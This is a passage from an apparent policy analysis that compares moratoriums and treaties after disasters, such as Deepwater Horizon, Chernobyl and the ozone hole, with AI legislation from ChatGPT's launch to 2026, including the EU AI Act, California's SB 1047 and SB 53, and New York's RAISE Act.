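The United States also ordered a pause after a disaster, but Congress did not turn it into a statute. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a leak that lasted nearly three months. In late May, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked that order in June, and the department replaced it in July. The House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), a staff report critical of the administration, lists the choice between a broad moratorium and a ban on only the riskiest practices as one of President Barack Obama's three crucial decisions.

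The department also reformed the regulator without waiting for Congress. One agency had leased the seabed, enforced safety rules and collected the revenue. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar divided these tasks among three new bureaus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2010). In October the department issued binding new rules on drilling and workplace safety and lifted the moratorium early for companies that complied. The first of these rules came about four and a half months after the moratorium began, almost exactly as long as Germany took to pass its statute.

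Congress had enacted little by October, although members had introduced more than 150 proposals and Senate committees had held at least 30 hearings, according to Congressional Research Service analyst Ramseur (2010). Obama had signed two bills with oil spill provisions, most of which were short-term. A third bill, on the Coast Guard, would make more substantial changes and was awaiting his signature.

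The House had also passed a much broader bill, the CLEAR Act, at the end of July. In the Congressional Record's *Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources Act of 2010* (2010), Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican, calls for a law focused on the lessons of the spill and objects that this bill is not one. Kahn found that sponsors of bills after earlier disasters also lost votes by asking for more. The Senate had comparable bills on its calendar but never passed one. The Congressional Research Service reported that members of the next Congress were still only proposing changes to offshore safety and to the rules on liability.

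The moratorium and the new rules probably relieved some of the pressure on Congress by addressing the most alarming risk, another blowout. But disagreement in the Senate could have stopped the bill even without the pause. Relying on an agency also limited the response, because Interior could tighten drilling standards under a 1953 statute but could not rewrite the liability scheme Congress had created in 1990.

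### A funding pause that ended in a review

A government can pause research it funds without passing a new law. On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, which it defined as experiments that make viruses such as avian influenza, SARS and MERS more transmissible or more deadly. The decision followed several safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and avian flu, according to *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017).

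The pause ended on December 19, 2017, after more than three years, when the health department issued a framework for deciding which projects to fund (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). Both the funding agency and a department-level group would review the riskiest proposals. Like the 1976 guidelines, the framework applied only to federally funded research, so privately funded laboratories had no duty to follow it.

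NIH's director, Francis Collins, did not regard the framework as a significant shift. He pointed out in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the moratorium. Some scientists still doubted that the benefits of the work outweighed its dangers. Others welcomed the framework but had questions, such as how journals should publish the results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

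Three years was plenty of time to write a statute, but few politicians had much reason to demand one because the breaches had not caused an epidemic and the government already controlled the grants. The exceptions probably also made a long pause easier to tolerate. A complete halt would have given researchers a stronger reason to press for permanent rules that let them resume.

### Waiting for Congress on facial recognition

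In June 2020, during nationwide protests over policing, three technology companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days. IBM said it would stop selling the technology, and its chief executive wrote to Congress on June 8 calling for police reform, Fortune (2020) reported. On June 10 Amazon suspended police use of its system, Rekognition, for a year, but kept supplying it to groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped the pause "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules." The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not been selling its system to police and would not do so until there was a national law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police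 use of its facial recognition*.

The Democrats' police reform package would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned it on body cameras. The House passed the package, but the Senate did not. There was still no federal law in May 2021, when Amazon indefinitely extended its one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software.

Amazon's pause did not lead to a law, but there is little sign that it replaced one. Common Dreams (2020) reported that rights groups dismissed the pause as a "public relations stunt", so it did not satisfy the people who most wanted a law. The facial recognition rules were also a small part of a package that senators were disputing for other reasons. The one-year limit put no pressure on Congress, because Amazon could extend the pause at any time.

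### When voluntary restraint weakens demand for law

Theory and experiments give some support to the idea that companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models a contest between a company, activists and a regulator. In the model, when the regulator is present, the company regulates itself to forestall a public rule, and activists continue boycotts to make one more likely.

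In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) tested how voters, activists and government officials, who often demand environmental rules, reacted to information about voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less supportive of stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

The 1974 moratorium met that condition, since every laboratory observed it. The facial recognition pauses did not, because other suppliers kept selling to police. By this test, the partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would do little to weaken demand for a law unless most of their rivals stopped too. The experiments were about environmental rules, and they measured what people wanted rather than what legislatures do.

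Critics can also undo the reassurance. Kolcava's *Greenwashing and Public Demand for Government Regulation* reports an experiment with two real industry cases, in which people thought less of companies' self-regulation after reading an accusation of greenwashing. The charge that Amazon's moratorium was a stunt may have had the same effect.

### What Germany had and the others lacked

| Pause | Who started it | Start | What bound anyone afterwards | Days from start |
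|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, worldwide | Scientists | July 26, 1974 | In the US, NIH guidelines as a condition of funding | 698 |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | City council, with the universities' agreement | July 7, 1976 | City ordinance | 215 |
| German reactors | Federal government | March 15, 2011 | National statute | 138 |
| US deepwater drilling | Interior Department | Late May 2010 | Agency rules | About 140 |
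| Gain-of-function research | US government, as funder | October 17, 2014 | Review as a condition of funding | 1,159 |
| Facial recognition, Amazon | Company | June 10, 2020 | No federal law | None |

In Germany, those who started the pause could also make the law. Merkel's government ordered the reactors shut down and had the Bundestag majority to keep them shut by law. Cambridge's council could also do both, though only for its city. The scientists, the Interior Department and Amazon could each start a pause, but they needed Congress to pass a statute.

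Germany stood apart in how far its politicians agreed on what to do. By June 2011 its largest parties had agreed to phase out nuclear power and differed mainly on the pace, while members of Congress who wanted a law on recombinant DNA could not agree on whether it should override cities' own rules. The United States had also had a disaster, and one closer to home. Deepwater Horizon killed people in the United States and polluted its coast, whereas Fukushima was on the other side of the world from Germany. Congress also had bills on recombinant DNA, drilling and facial recognition.

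The German law was also simple to write. It named the plants and gave each a closing date. A law that lets an activity continue safely needs standards, tests and inspectors, so it helped the Cambridge council that it could copy NIH's guidelines. A statute that kept AI training halted could be as short as Germany's, but one that let training resume under conditions would need far more detail. Germany had a ready majority, an earlier phase-out to return to and a simple remedy all at once, so its case can't show which of these mattered most.

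### When guidelines are enough

Some participants in the 1974 moratorium consider the lack of a statute a success. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without any documented hazard to public health. Americans got the benefits of the technology and avoided restrictive national legislation. The guidelines were also easy to change. NIH relaxed them repeatedly, and in 1981 it exempted research with the standard strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Under a detailed statute, Congress might have had to vote on each change.

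This safety record is weaker evidence for the guidelines than it looks. Berg himself reports that nearly everyone now thinks the experiments posed no risk. If so, almost any rules would have had the same result. Fredrickson insisted that people judging Asilomar should not count the later absence of accidents, because nobody could have known about it in 1975. A fairer claim is that the guidelines got nearly all laboratories to take precautions when the risks were uncertain, sooner than Congress could have.

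The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA worked partly because NIH paid for most of the research. Frontier AI developers pay for their own training, so a government has no grant to withhold from them. Paul Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. He thought it had succeeded because scientists raised the alarm themselves and agreed on a plan before a permanent opposition could form. The newer disputes often involved economic self-interest and clashes of values that a conference could not resolve. AI developers have also raised the alarm about their own work, but they have much more money at stake than the biologists did.

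Guidelines did not replace law everywhere. By the time Fredrickson looked back in 1991, about 15 years after the scientists at Asilomar voted to end the pause, Britain had a statutory authority for recombinant DNA, and the European Community was preparing directives that would require all its member states to legislate.

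## Treaties after nuclear and environmental shocks

Germany's government could turn its reactor moratorium into a statute, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The treaty's content therefore depends heavily on the most reluctant country whose membership matters.

Governments have sometimes concluded treaties quickly. They agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident, though a treaty on reactor safety took eight years. In 1963, two years after a moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed, the main nuclear powers banned tests everywhere except underground. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came 28 months after scientists reported a hole in that layer. Each time, negotiators saved time by leaving out issues they could not settle. Governments resolved some of these issues within a few years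 but never resolved others.

### A duty to report accidents

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. On May 21, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy, ordered work on two treaties. Experts from 62 countries met on July 21 and agreed on both texts by August 15, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted the treaties on September 26, 153 days after the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once.

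The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force a month later, on October 27. This was possible because only three states had to consent, and they could do so by signing, without a separate ratification (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Three did so on the first day. States could also apply the convention provisionally before it bound them. The companion treaty, on assistance after an accident, also needed only three states but entered into force four months later, in February 1987, probably because many countries had to pass legislation before they could join it.

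Much of the drafting predated Chernobyl. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Dutch, Swedish and American governments asked the IAEA to prepare a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of essays by nuclear lawyers published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, reports that the agency's members thought a treaty would take too long and settled for non-binding guidelines first. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting in 1985, and the experts who drafted the treaties in 1986 worked from them.

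Three Mile Island led to guidelines, and Chernobyl led to binding treaties on the same subjects. The most obvious difference is that Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders. Binding international safety rules had long covered ships and aircraft, but a reactor stays in one country, and until 1986 most governments treated its safety as that country's business.

The speed weakened the convention. A government must report a release of radioactive material only if it has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance for another State". Norbert Pelzer, a contributor to the collection, objects that the country where the accident happens makes that judgment itself. The Soviet Union maintained after Chernobyl that the release had not harmed other countries, so by his reading it could have stayed silent without breaching the convention. States can also opt out of binding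 arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice when they join.

Negotiators turned down stronger versions. The Netherlands wanted governments to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, and the conference referred the idea to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The duty to report excluded accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five declared nuclear powers promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbor. An early draft of the assistance treaty obliged governments to use their "best endeavours" to help, but the final text obliges them only to decide promptly whether they will.

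The effect of the notification duty is hard to establish. Twelve years later, the IAEA Bulletin (1998) reported that no one had ever needed to invoke it formally. The assistance treaty was first used in 1987, after a radiological accident in Goiânia, Brazil. Pelzer still counts both treaties as progress, since the alternative was a vague customary principle of good neighborliness. However, the notification duty has mostly applied to governments that were willing to comply, so it hasn't really been tested.

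### Why reactor safety took eight years

The IAEA also had plenty of material for a treaty on reactor safety. By the time of the Chernobyl accident, it had prepared five codes of practice and 55 safety guides for nuclear power plants, all of them voluntary. Yet the Convention on Nuclear Safety was not adopted until June 17, 1994, and entered into force only on October 24, 1996, ten and a half years after the accident.

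Most of the delay between the Chernobyl accident and the Convention on Nuclear Safety came before negotiations started. Jankowitsch and Flakus, in *International convention on nuclear safety*, trace the treaty to an IAEA conference in September 1991, more than five years after the accident. The work then took 33 months, including seven meetings of a large expert group. Technical drafting was therefore a smaller obstacle than governments' unwillingness to begin. The collapse of the Soviet bloc probably helped change their minds, because it left newly independent states responsible for Chernobyl-type reactors.

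A duty to report was easier to accept than uniform safety rules. A single reporting rule can serve every country. Uniform safety rules are complicated because reactor types and sites differ, as Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, pointed out in the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1986). Reporting also costs almost nothing until an accident happens, while a safety standard can require expensive changes to plants that are running normally, or force them to close. Every country near another country's reactor also gains from a prompt warning.

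Governments' desire to control their own nuclear programs mattered at least as much as cost. Pelzer argues that they saw these programs as proof of technical ability and as a vital source of energy, so they regarded outside influence on licensing as interference. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document of the Special Session* (1986), which diplomats prepared for the meeting that adopted the two emergency treaties, reaffirmed that each country was itself responsible for the safety of its nuclear activities. A government that reports an accident gives up some secrecy, but it still decides how to run its reactors. An AI incident channel between the United States and China would likewise require less of each government than common safety rules would.

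When negotiations began, governments disagreed about what the treaty should cover. A mainly European group of countries with few or no reactors wanted it to cover the whole civilian fuel cycle, including research reactors and waste, and some wanted mandatory checks by the IAEA. Countries with large nuclear programs wanted broad principles for power plants alone. The IAEA's staff suggested a general treaty, with detailed protocols that governments could add over time. The countries with large programs preferred a single text without protocols, and they largely got their way.

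The convention covers only civilian nuclear power plants on land. Governments must license and inspect them and keep their regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. If they can't bring an old plant up to standard, they should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but they may consider energy needs and social and economic effects when deciding the timing. Countries that depended on old reactors could therefore join without closing them immediately.

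At least every three years, each member of the treaty must submit a report on its own compliance and attend a meeting where the other members question it. The negotiators called the treaty an "incentive convention," meaning that it relies on each country's interest in safety and on peer pressure. Members that disagree about what the treaty requires must consult each other. The treaty has no inspectors to enforce it and provides no penalties.

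In the same collection, three IAEA lawyers report that the reviews worked better than skeptics had predicted. About three times as many delegates attended the second meeting as the first, and many governments began publishing their reports. The lawyers were assessing a process their own agency supports, and attendance is only a rough sign of safer reactors. Still, members had to explain their practices to foreign experts, which none of the emergency treaties required.

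The convention also needed more support before it could take effect. Twenty-two states had to ratify it, including 17 with a reactor that had operated, which took 28 months from adoption. The threshold ensured that about half of the 32 countries that then had working nuclear power plants were members from the start. By 2005, all of them had joined.

Compensation was even harder to agree on. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to consider paying and argued that no international mechanism existed for deciding who was liable. Two separate treaty systems on nuclear liability did exist, and negotiators spent two years from 1986 on a protocol to link them, drawing on groundwork from the early 1970s. But when they finished, none of the Eastern European countries with centrally planned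 economies had signed the global liability treaty. A broader reform came only in 1997.

### The test moratorium and the partial ban

The nuclear powers had faced a similar dispute over outside control a generation earlier. Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1955, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, though nothing bound them to continue the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

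Nearly three years without nuclear tests had not produced a treaty, because the two sides could not agree on how to detect cheating. A seismograph can detect an underground explosion, but the trace may look like a small earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to check unclear cases. A US negotiator recalls in an oral history from ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, that the United States would accept no plan without such inspections. The Soviet government regarded them as spying and at one point offered two or three at most, but the United States insisted on more.

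In October 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In April 1963 the Americans and British proposed sending senior negotiators to Moscow, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted. On July 2 he withdrew his offer of inspections but dropped his demand that any ban cover every kind of test. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, he said a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space was feasible because it would avoid the issue of inspections.

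The three governments settled the text that month and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963. It took effect on October 10, after all three had ratified it. The treaty created no inspection body, but each side could look for the other's tests with its own instruments. This worked well for open-air explosions because winds carry their radioactive debris across borders. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as they did not spread debris abroad.

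The treaty came more than four and a half years after the moratorium began but only about nine months after the missile crisis. Most accounts give the crisis a large part in bringing it about, while the Atomic Archive stresses public alarm at fallout from the tests that followed the moratorium. These explanations are hard to separate because those tests and the crisis came only about a year apart. In either case, the problem of checking underground tests remained unsolved, but leaders became willing to sign a treaty that left those tests out.

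The first moratorium gave negotiators time, but they did not reach an agreement. A second, narrower pause began in June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy pledged not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. The treaty followed eight weeks later. Kennedy's pledge covered tests that each side could detect from a distance, so it did not depend on inspections. A treaty was already close when he made the pledge, and there is no way of knowing whether it would have followed anyway.

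The treaty did not ban underground tests, so testing continued underground for decades. The treaty reduced fallout, but the Nuclear Museum cites the US State Department's view that it had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons. France and China did not sign. In 1988 some members proposed extending the ban to all tests. The United States opposed the change and could block it, because an amendment needs the approval of all three original members. Governments agreed on a separate comprehensive ban in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not.

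### How the ozone treaty kept moving

Governments began work on the ozone layer long before the hole appeared. They decided in 1981 to draft a general treaty, and on March 22, 1985, they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The main ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. According to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*, countries could not agree on specific limits, so the convention committed them to research and cooperation but set no binding cuts.

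Two months later, in May 1985, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. On September 16, 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did limit CFCs and related chemicals called halons. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* calls the discovery a catalyst, together with earlier research linking CFCs to ozone loss. The hole probably did make governments more willing to act. But the timetable was set before the hole was reported, because the conference in Vienna had already asked for new talks on CFC limits and aimed to conclude them in 1987. The sinking of the *Titanic* likewise sped up a radio bill that was already in progress.

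The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a general treaty to which members can add specific treaties called protocols. This structure let governments agree on institutions and scientific reviews in 1985 without first settling the cuts. It could also have delayed the Montreal Protocol, which could not take effect before the convention did. But according to the WTO, the convention entered into force on September 22, 1988, and the Protocol on January 1, 1989, only about three months later.

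By then, industry had reason to accept limits. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favor of an international limit and said it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them. Few substitutes were on sale when governments signed the Protocol, but a credible prospect of them was enough for agreement, and the treaty then gave companies a reason to invest in them. Underground testing had no comparable solution, because neither side had a substitute for inspections that the other would accept.

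The Protocol also gave countries a trade incentive to join. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and it provided for later restrictions on products containing them. A country that refused to join would lose access to members' markets and supplies. This worked only if the largest users were members, so the treaty could not take effect until at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, which in practice required the United States and the European Community to take part.

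The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the late 1990s, and many developing countries could wait ten years longer. Members could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, by vote if they failed to reach consensus, and the new limits bound every member without further ratification. They used this power in 1990 to schedule a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries up to 1996. Adding chemicals required a formal amendment, which each country had to ratify. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* reports five amendments.

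Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and trade figures every year. In 1987 the negotiators left the procedure for dealing with violations to a later meeting. They also left out several ozone-destroying chemicals and a fund to help poorer countries comply. Members added all of these within about five years. China and India, which had stayed out at first, joined after governments created the fund, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

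### What recurs and what does not

| Treaty | Starting event | Days to adoption or signature | Days to entry into force | Consent needed | How members check compliance | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification | Chernobyl, April 26, 1986 | 153 | 184 | Any 3 states | Reports from the country concerned | Weapons accidents; accidents without effects abroad |
| Assistance | Chernobyl | 153 | 306 | Any 3 states | No system of review | A duty to provide help |
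| Nuclear safety | Chernobyl | 2,974 | 3,834 | 22 states, 17 of them with reactors | National reports and peer review | Detailed standards; penalties; most other nuclear facilities |
| Partial test ban | End of the Cuban missile crisis, October 28, 1962 | 281 | 347 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | Each country's own instruments | Underground tests |
| Montreal Protocol | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | About 850 | About 1,325 | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | National data; trade limits on non-members | Full phase-out; some chemicals; funding; procedure for violations |

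None of the five treaties gives foreign inspectors a right to enter a member's territory. Negotiators either chose obligations that outsiders could monitor from a distance or trusted governments to report on themselves. This is the treaties' most consistent feature. It suggests that a treaty that depends on intrusive inspection will take much longer, though five treaties from two fields can't show how much longer.

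All five also built on earlier work. The emergency treaties grew out of guidelines, the test ban out of eight years of talks, and the Montreal Protocol out of the Vienna Convention. Earlier work was not enough by itself, however, because governments also have to want binding rules on the subject. The IAEA's existing safety codes, for example, did not lead to a quick treaty on reactor safety.

The number of states whose consent a treaty requires mainly affects the last stage, from adoption or signature to entry into force. This took 31 days for the notification convention, 66 for the test ban, about 470 for the Montreal Protocol and 860 for the safety convention. All four were faster than the median of 4.4 years for environmental treaties in Mazzega's data. The drawback of a low threshold is that a treaty with three members does little unless they are the states that matter most. The test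 ban specified which three states had to consent. The notification convention accepted any three, although many more countries soon joined.

The starting events were a disaster, a near miss and a scientific measurement, so a treaty can follow an event that causes no visible deaths. A shock can also produce no treaty, as happened after Three Mile Island. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, governments adopted an action plan whose main legal emphasis, according to the IAEA, was on carrying out existing treaties. This suggests that existing treaties can reduce demand for a new one, as existing criminal law may have reduced demand for new law in the case of He Jiankui.

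People often credit the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions on non-members, its rule letting members tighten targets by vote, and an industry that was preparing substitutes. No other treaty in the table had any of these features, and because the Protocol had all three, its record can't show which of them it needed. A framework convention isn't always necessary. Governments rejected that structure for reactor safety and still reached an agreement, but they had no quick way to strengthen it afterwards.

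## AI laws from ChatGPT to mid-2026

No AI incident before July 2026 resembled Bhopal or Chernobyl. The launch of OpenAI's popular chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, set off more AI rule-making than any other event. China issued binding rules on generative AI 222 days after the launch, and the EU signed a law covering the underlying models after 561 days. The US Congress had passed no law on frontier models by July 2026.

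### China's head start

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, released draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023). The regulator and six other agencies issued the final rules, called the Interim Measures, on July 10, and the rules took effect on August 15.

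On November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch, the regulator had already finished rules on "deep synthesis", a term that covers most AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, explains that officials judged those rules inadequate almost at once because they had written them with deepfakes in mind. Labeling helps with fake videos but does little about a chatbot's false answers. The rules also did not cover services that ran offline. The new draft covered nearly the same systems and reused an existing registry in which developers describe how they train and use their algorithms.

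The earlier rules took much longer. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) traces them back to 2017 to 2020, when the Communist Party grew alarmed by news apps whose algorithms chose the stories and by face-swap videos. Officials tried stopgap measures and commissioned studies. They signed the rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and those on deep synthesis eleven months later. Counting from ChatGPT's release therefore makes China's rulemaking look faster than it was, much as counting from the sinking of the *Titanic* does for the Radio Act.

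One provision in the algorithm rules did follow a sudden public outcry, though the rules themselves were already in development for unrelated reasons. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps set routes and deadlines that endangered couriers. Within a year, Sheehan writes, the regulator had added protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

China acted quickly, but it also loosened its rules along the way. The April draft required providers to ensure that training data and outputs were "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could guarantee. The final version calls for effective measures to improve training data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The draft also covered research, whereas the final rules apply only to services open to the public in mainland China, as *Securing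 the Future of GenAI* (2024) notes. Public debate among scholars and companies led the regulator to make these concessions within three months, even though it had no legislature to persuade.

China has been slow to pass an AI statute. In June 2023 the State Council, roughly the country's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a general AI law that year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that China had still not enacted one by October 2026, although its regulators had added binding rules on labelling AI-generated content in the meantime.

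### A European law already under way

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that a model that can do almost anything doesn't fit such a scheme.

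The member states' ministers agreed their position on December 6, 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). ChatGPT had appeared six days earlier, too late to shape the text, but the ministers had already included articles on general-purpose AI and left the Commission to fill in the details later. The European Parliament's version of June 14, 2023, was the first to take full account of the new chatbots. It included separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which developers build many products.

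Several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's approach in the negotiations that autumn. General-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects, and negotiators settled it on December 8 only after a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the EU signed the act on June 13.

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission about those models and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control. The Commission could not penalize violations until August 2, 2026, when it gained enforcement powers that include demanding access to a model and fining its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide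 turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Enforcement began 1,341 days after ChatGPT's launch and more than five years after the Act was proposed.

ChatGPT probably changed the AI Act's content more than its timing. The act took almost 38 months from proposal to signature, nearly twice the recent average for EU legislation, and the fight over general-purpose models may have delayed it. But without ChatGPT, the final duties on those models would probably have been much vaguer.

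### A block in Italy and a letter from researchers

Italy acted sooner than China or the EU because it could use existing law. On March 30, 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and no way to keep young children off the service. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on April 28 after adding privacy notices, an opt-out and an age check.

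The order was based on the EU's general data-protection law, which had applied since 2018, so the regulator could enforce the pause, which led to changes within four weeks. But privacy law covers only some of AI's dangers. The Italian authority had no comparable power over a model that respected users' data but helped someone attack a power grid.

A week before the Italian order, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a much broader halt. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year.

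No laboratory announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter, and no legislature enacted one. In their 1974 letter, the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed stopping experiments that they and their peers carried out, mostly with public money. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter. Many of those who signed had no training runs to stop, and nobody had drafted a law that would require others to stop theirs.

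The letter may still have helped put frontier models on the agenda, but its effect can't be separated from that of GPT-4, released eight days earlier. China published its draft less than three weeks after the letter, which left little time for the letter to influence it. In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on October 30, 2023, 222 days after the letter. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their largest training runs and their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the nearest thing to a federal duty on frontier developers lasted under 15 months. Britain set up an institute to monitor the risks and hosted an international summit, but neither bound developers.

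### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came closest to a strict frontier law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- keep the ability to shut a model down completely;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

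The state's attorney general could have sued violators, with penalties tied to the cost of training. OpenAI opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that a threshold based on size and cost could exclude smaller models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill didn't account for where developers and their customers used a model.

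That same month Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of what the state should do instead. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but they recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. They also argued that lawmakers could rely on modelling, simulations and the history of other industries as well as on harm that had already happened. That argument mattered politically because California had no AI disaster to cite.

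Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, early in 2025, and expanded it after the experts reported. Newsom signed it on September 29, a year to the day after his veto. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take when they find them. The capabilities include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evading human control. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers must report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. The law also bars retaliation against employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

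SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. It caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size, so their liability is lower than it would have been under SB 1047. It also lacks the third-party evaluation that the experts had recommended.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The governor's veto also explains much of it. In Tsebelis's terms he was the most reluctant veto player, and the legislature could infer from his refusal roughly how strict a bill he would sign. Lobbying may have mattered chiefly through its effect on him. By September 2025 at least one developer, Anthropic, had come to endorse SB 53, which had not yet passed. That fits the idea that a law passes more easily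 once industry accepts it, but companies were accepting a much lighter law than the one he had vetoed.

### New York follows

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have run up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

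Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to Zhang and colleagues, the remaining duties are to publish and implement a framework for catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

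Both states began with a rule about which models a company may release and ended with rules about what it must disclose. Congress also settled for disclosure after Bhopal. Disclosure burdens a company less than a prohibition does, and a governor can sign a disclosure law without deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

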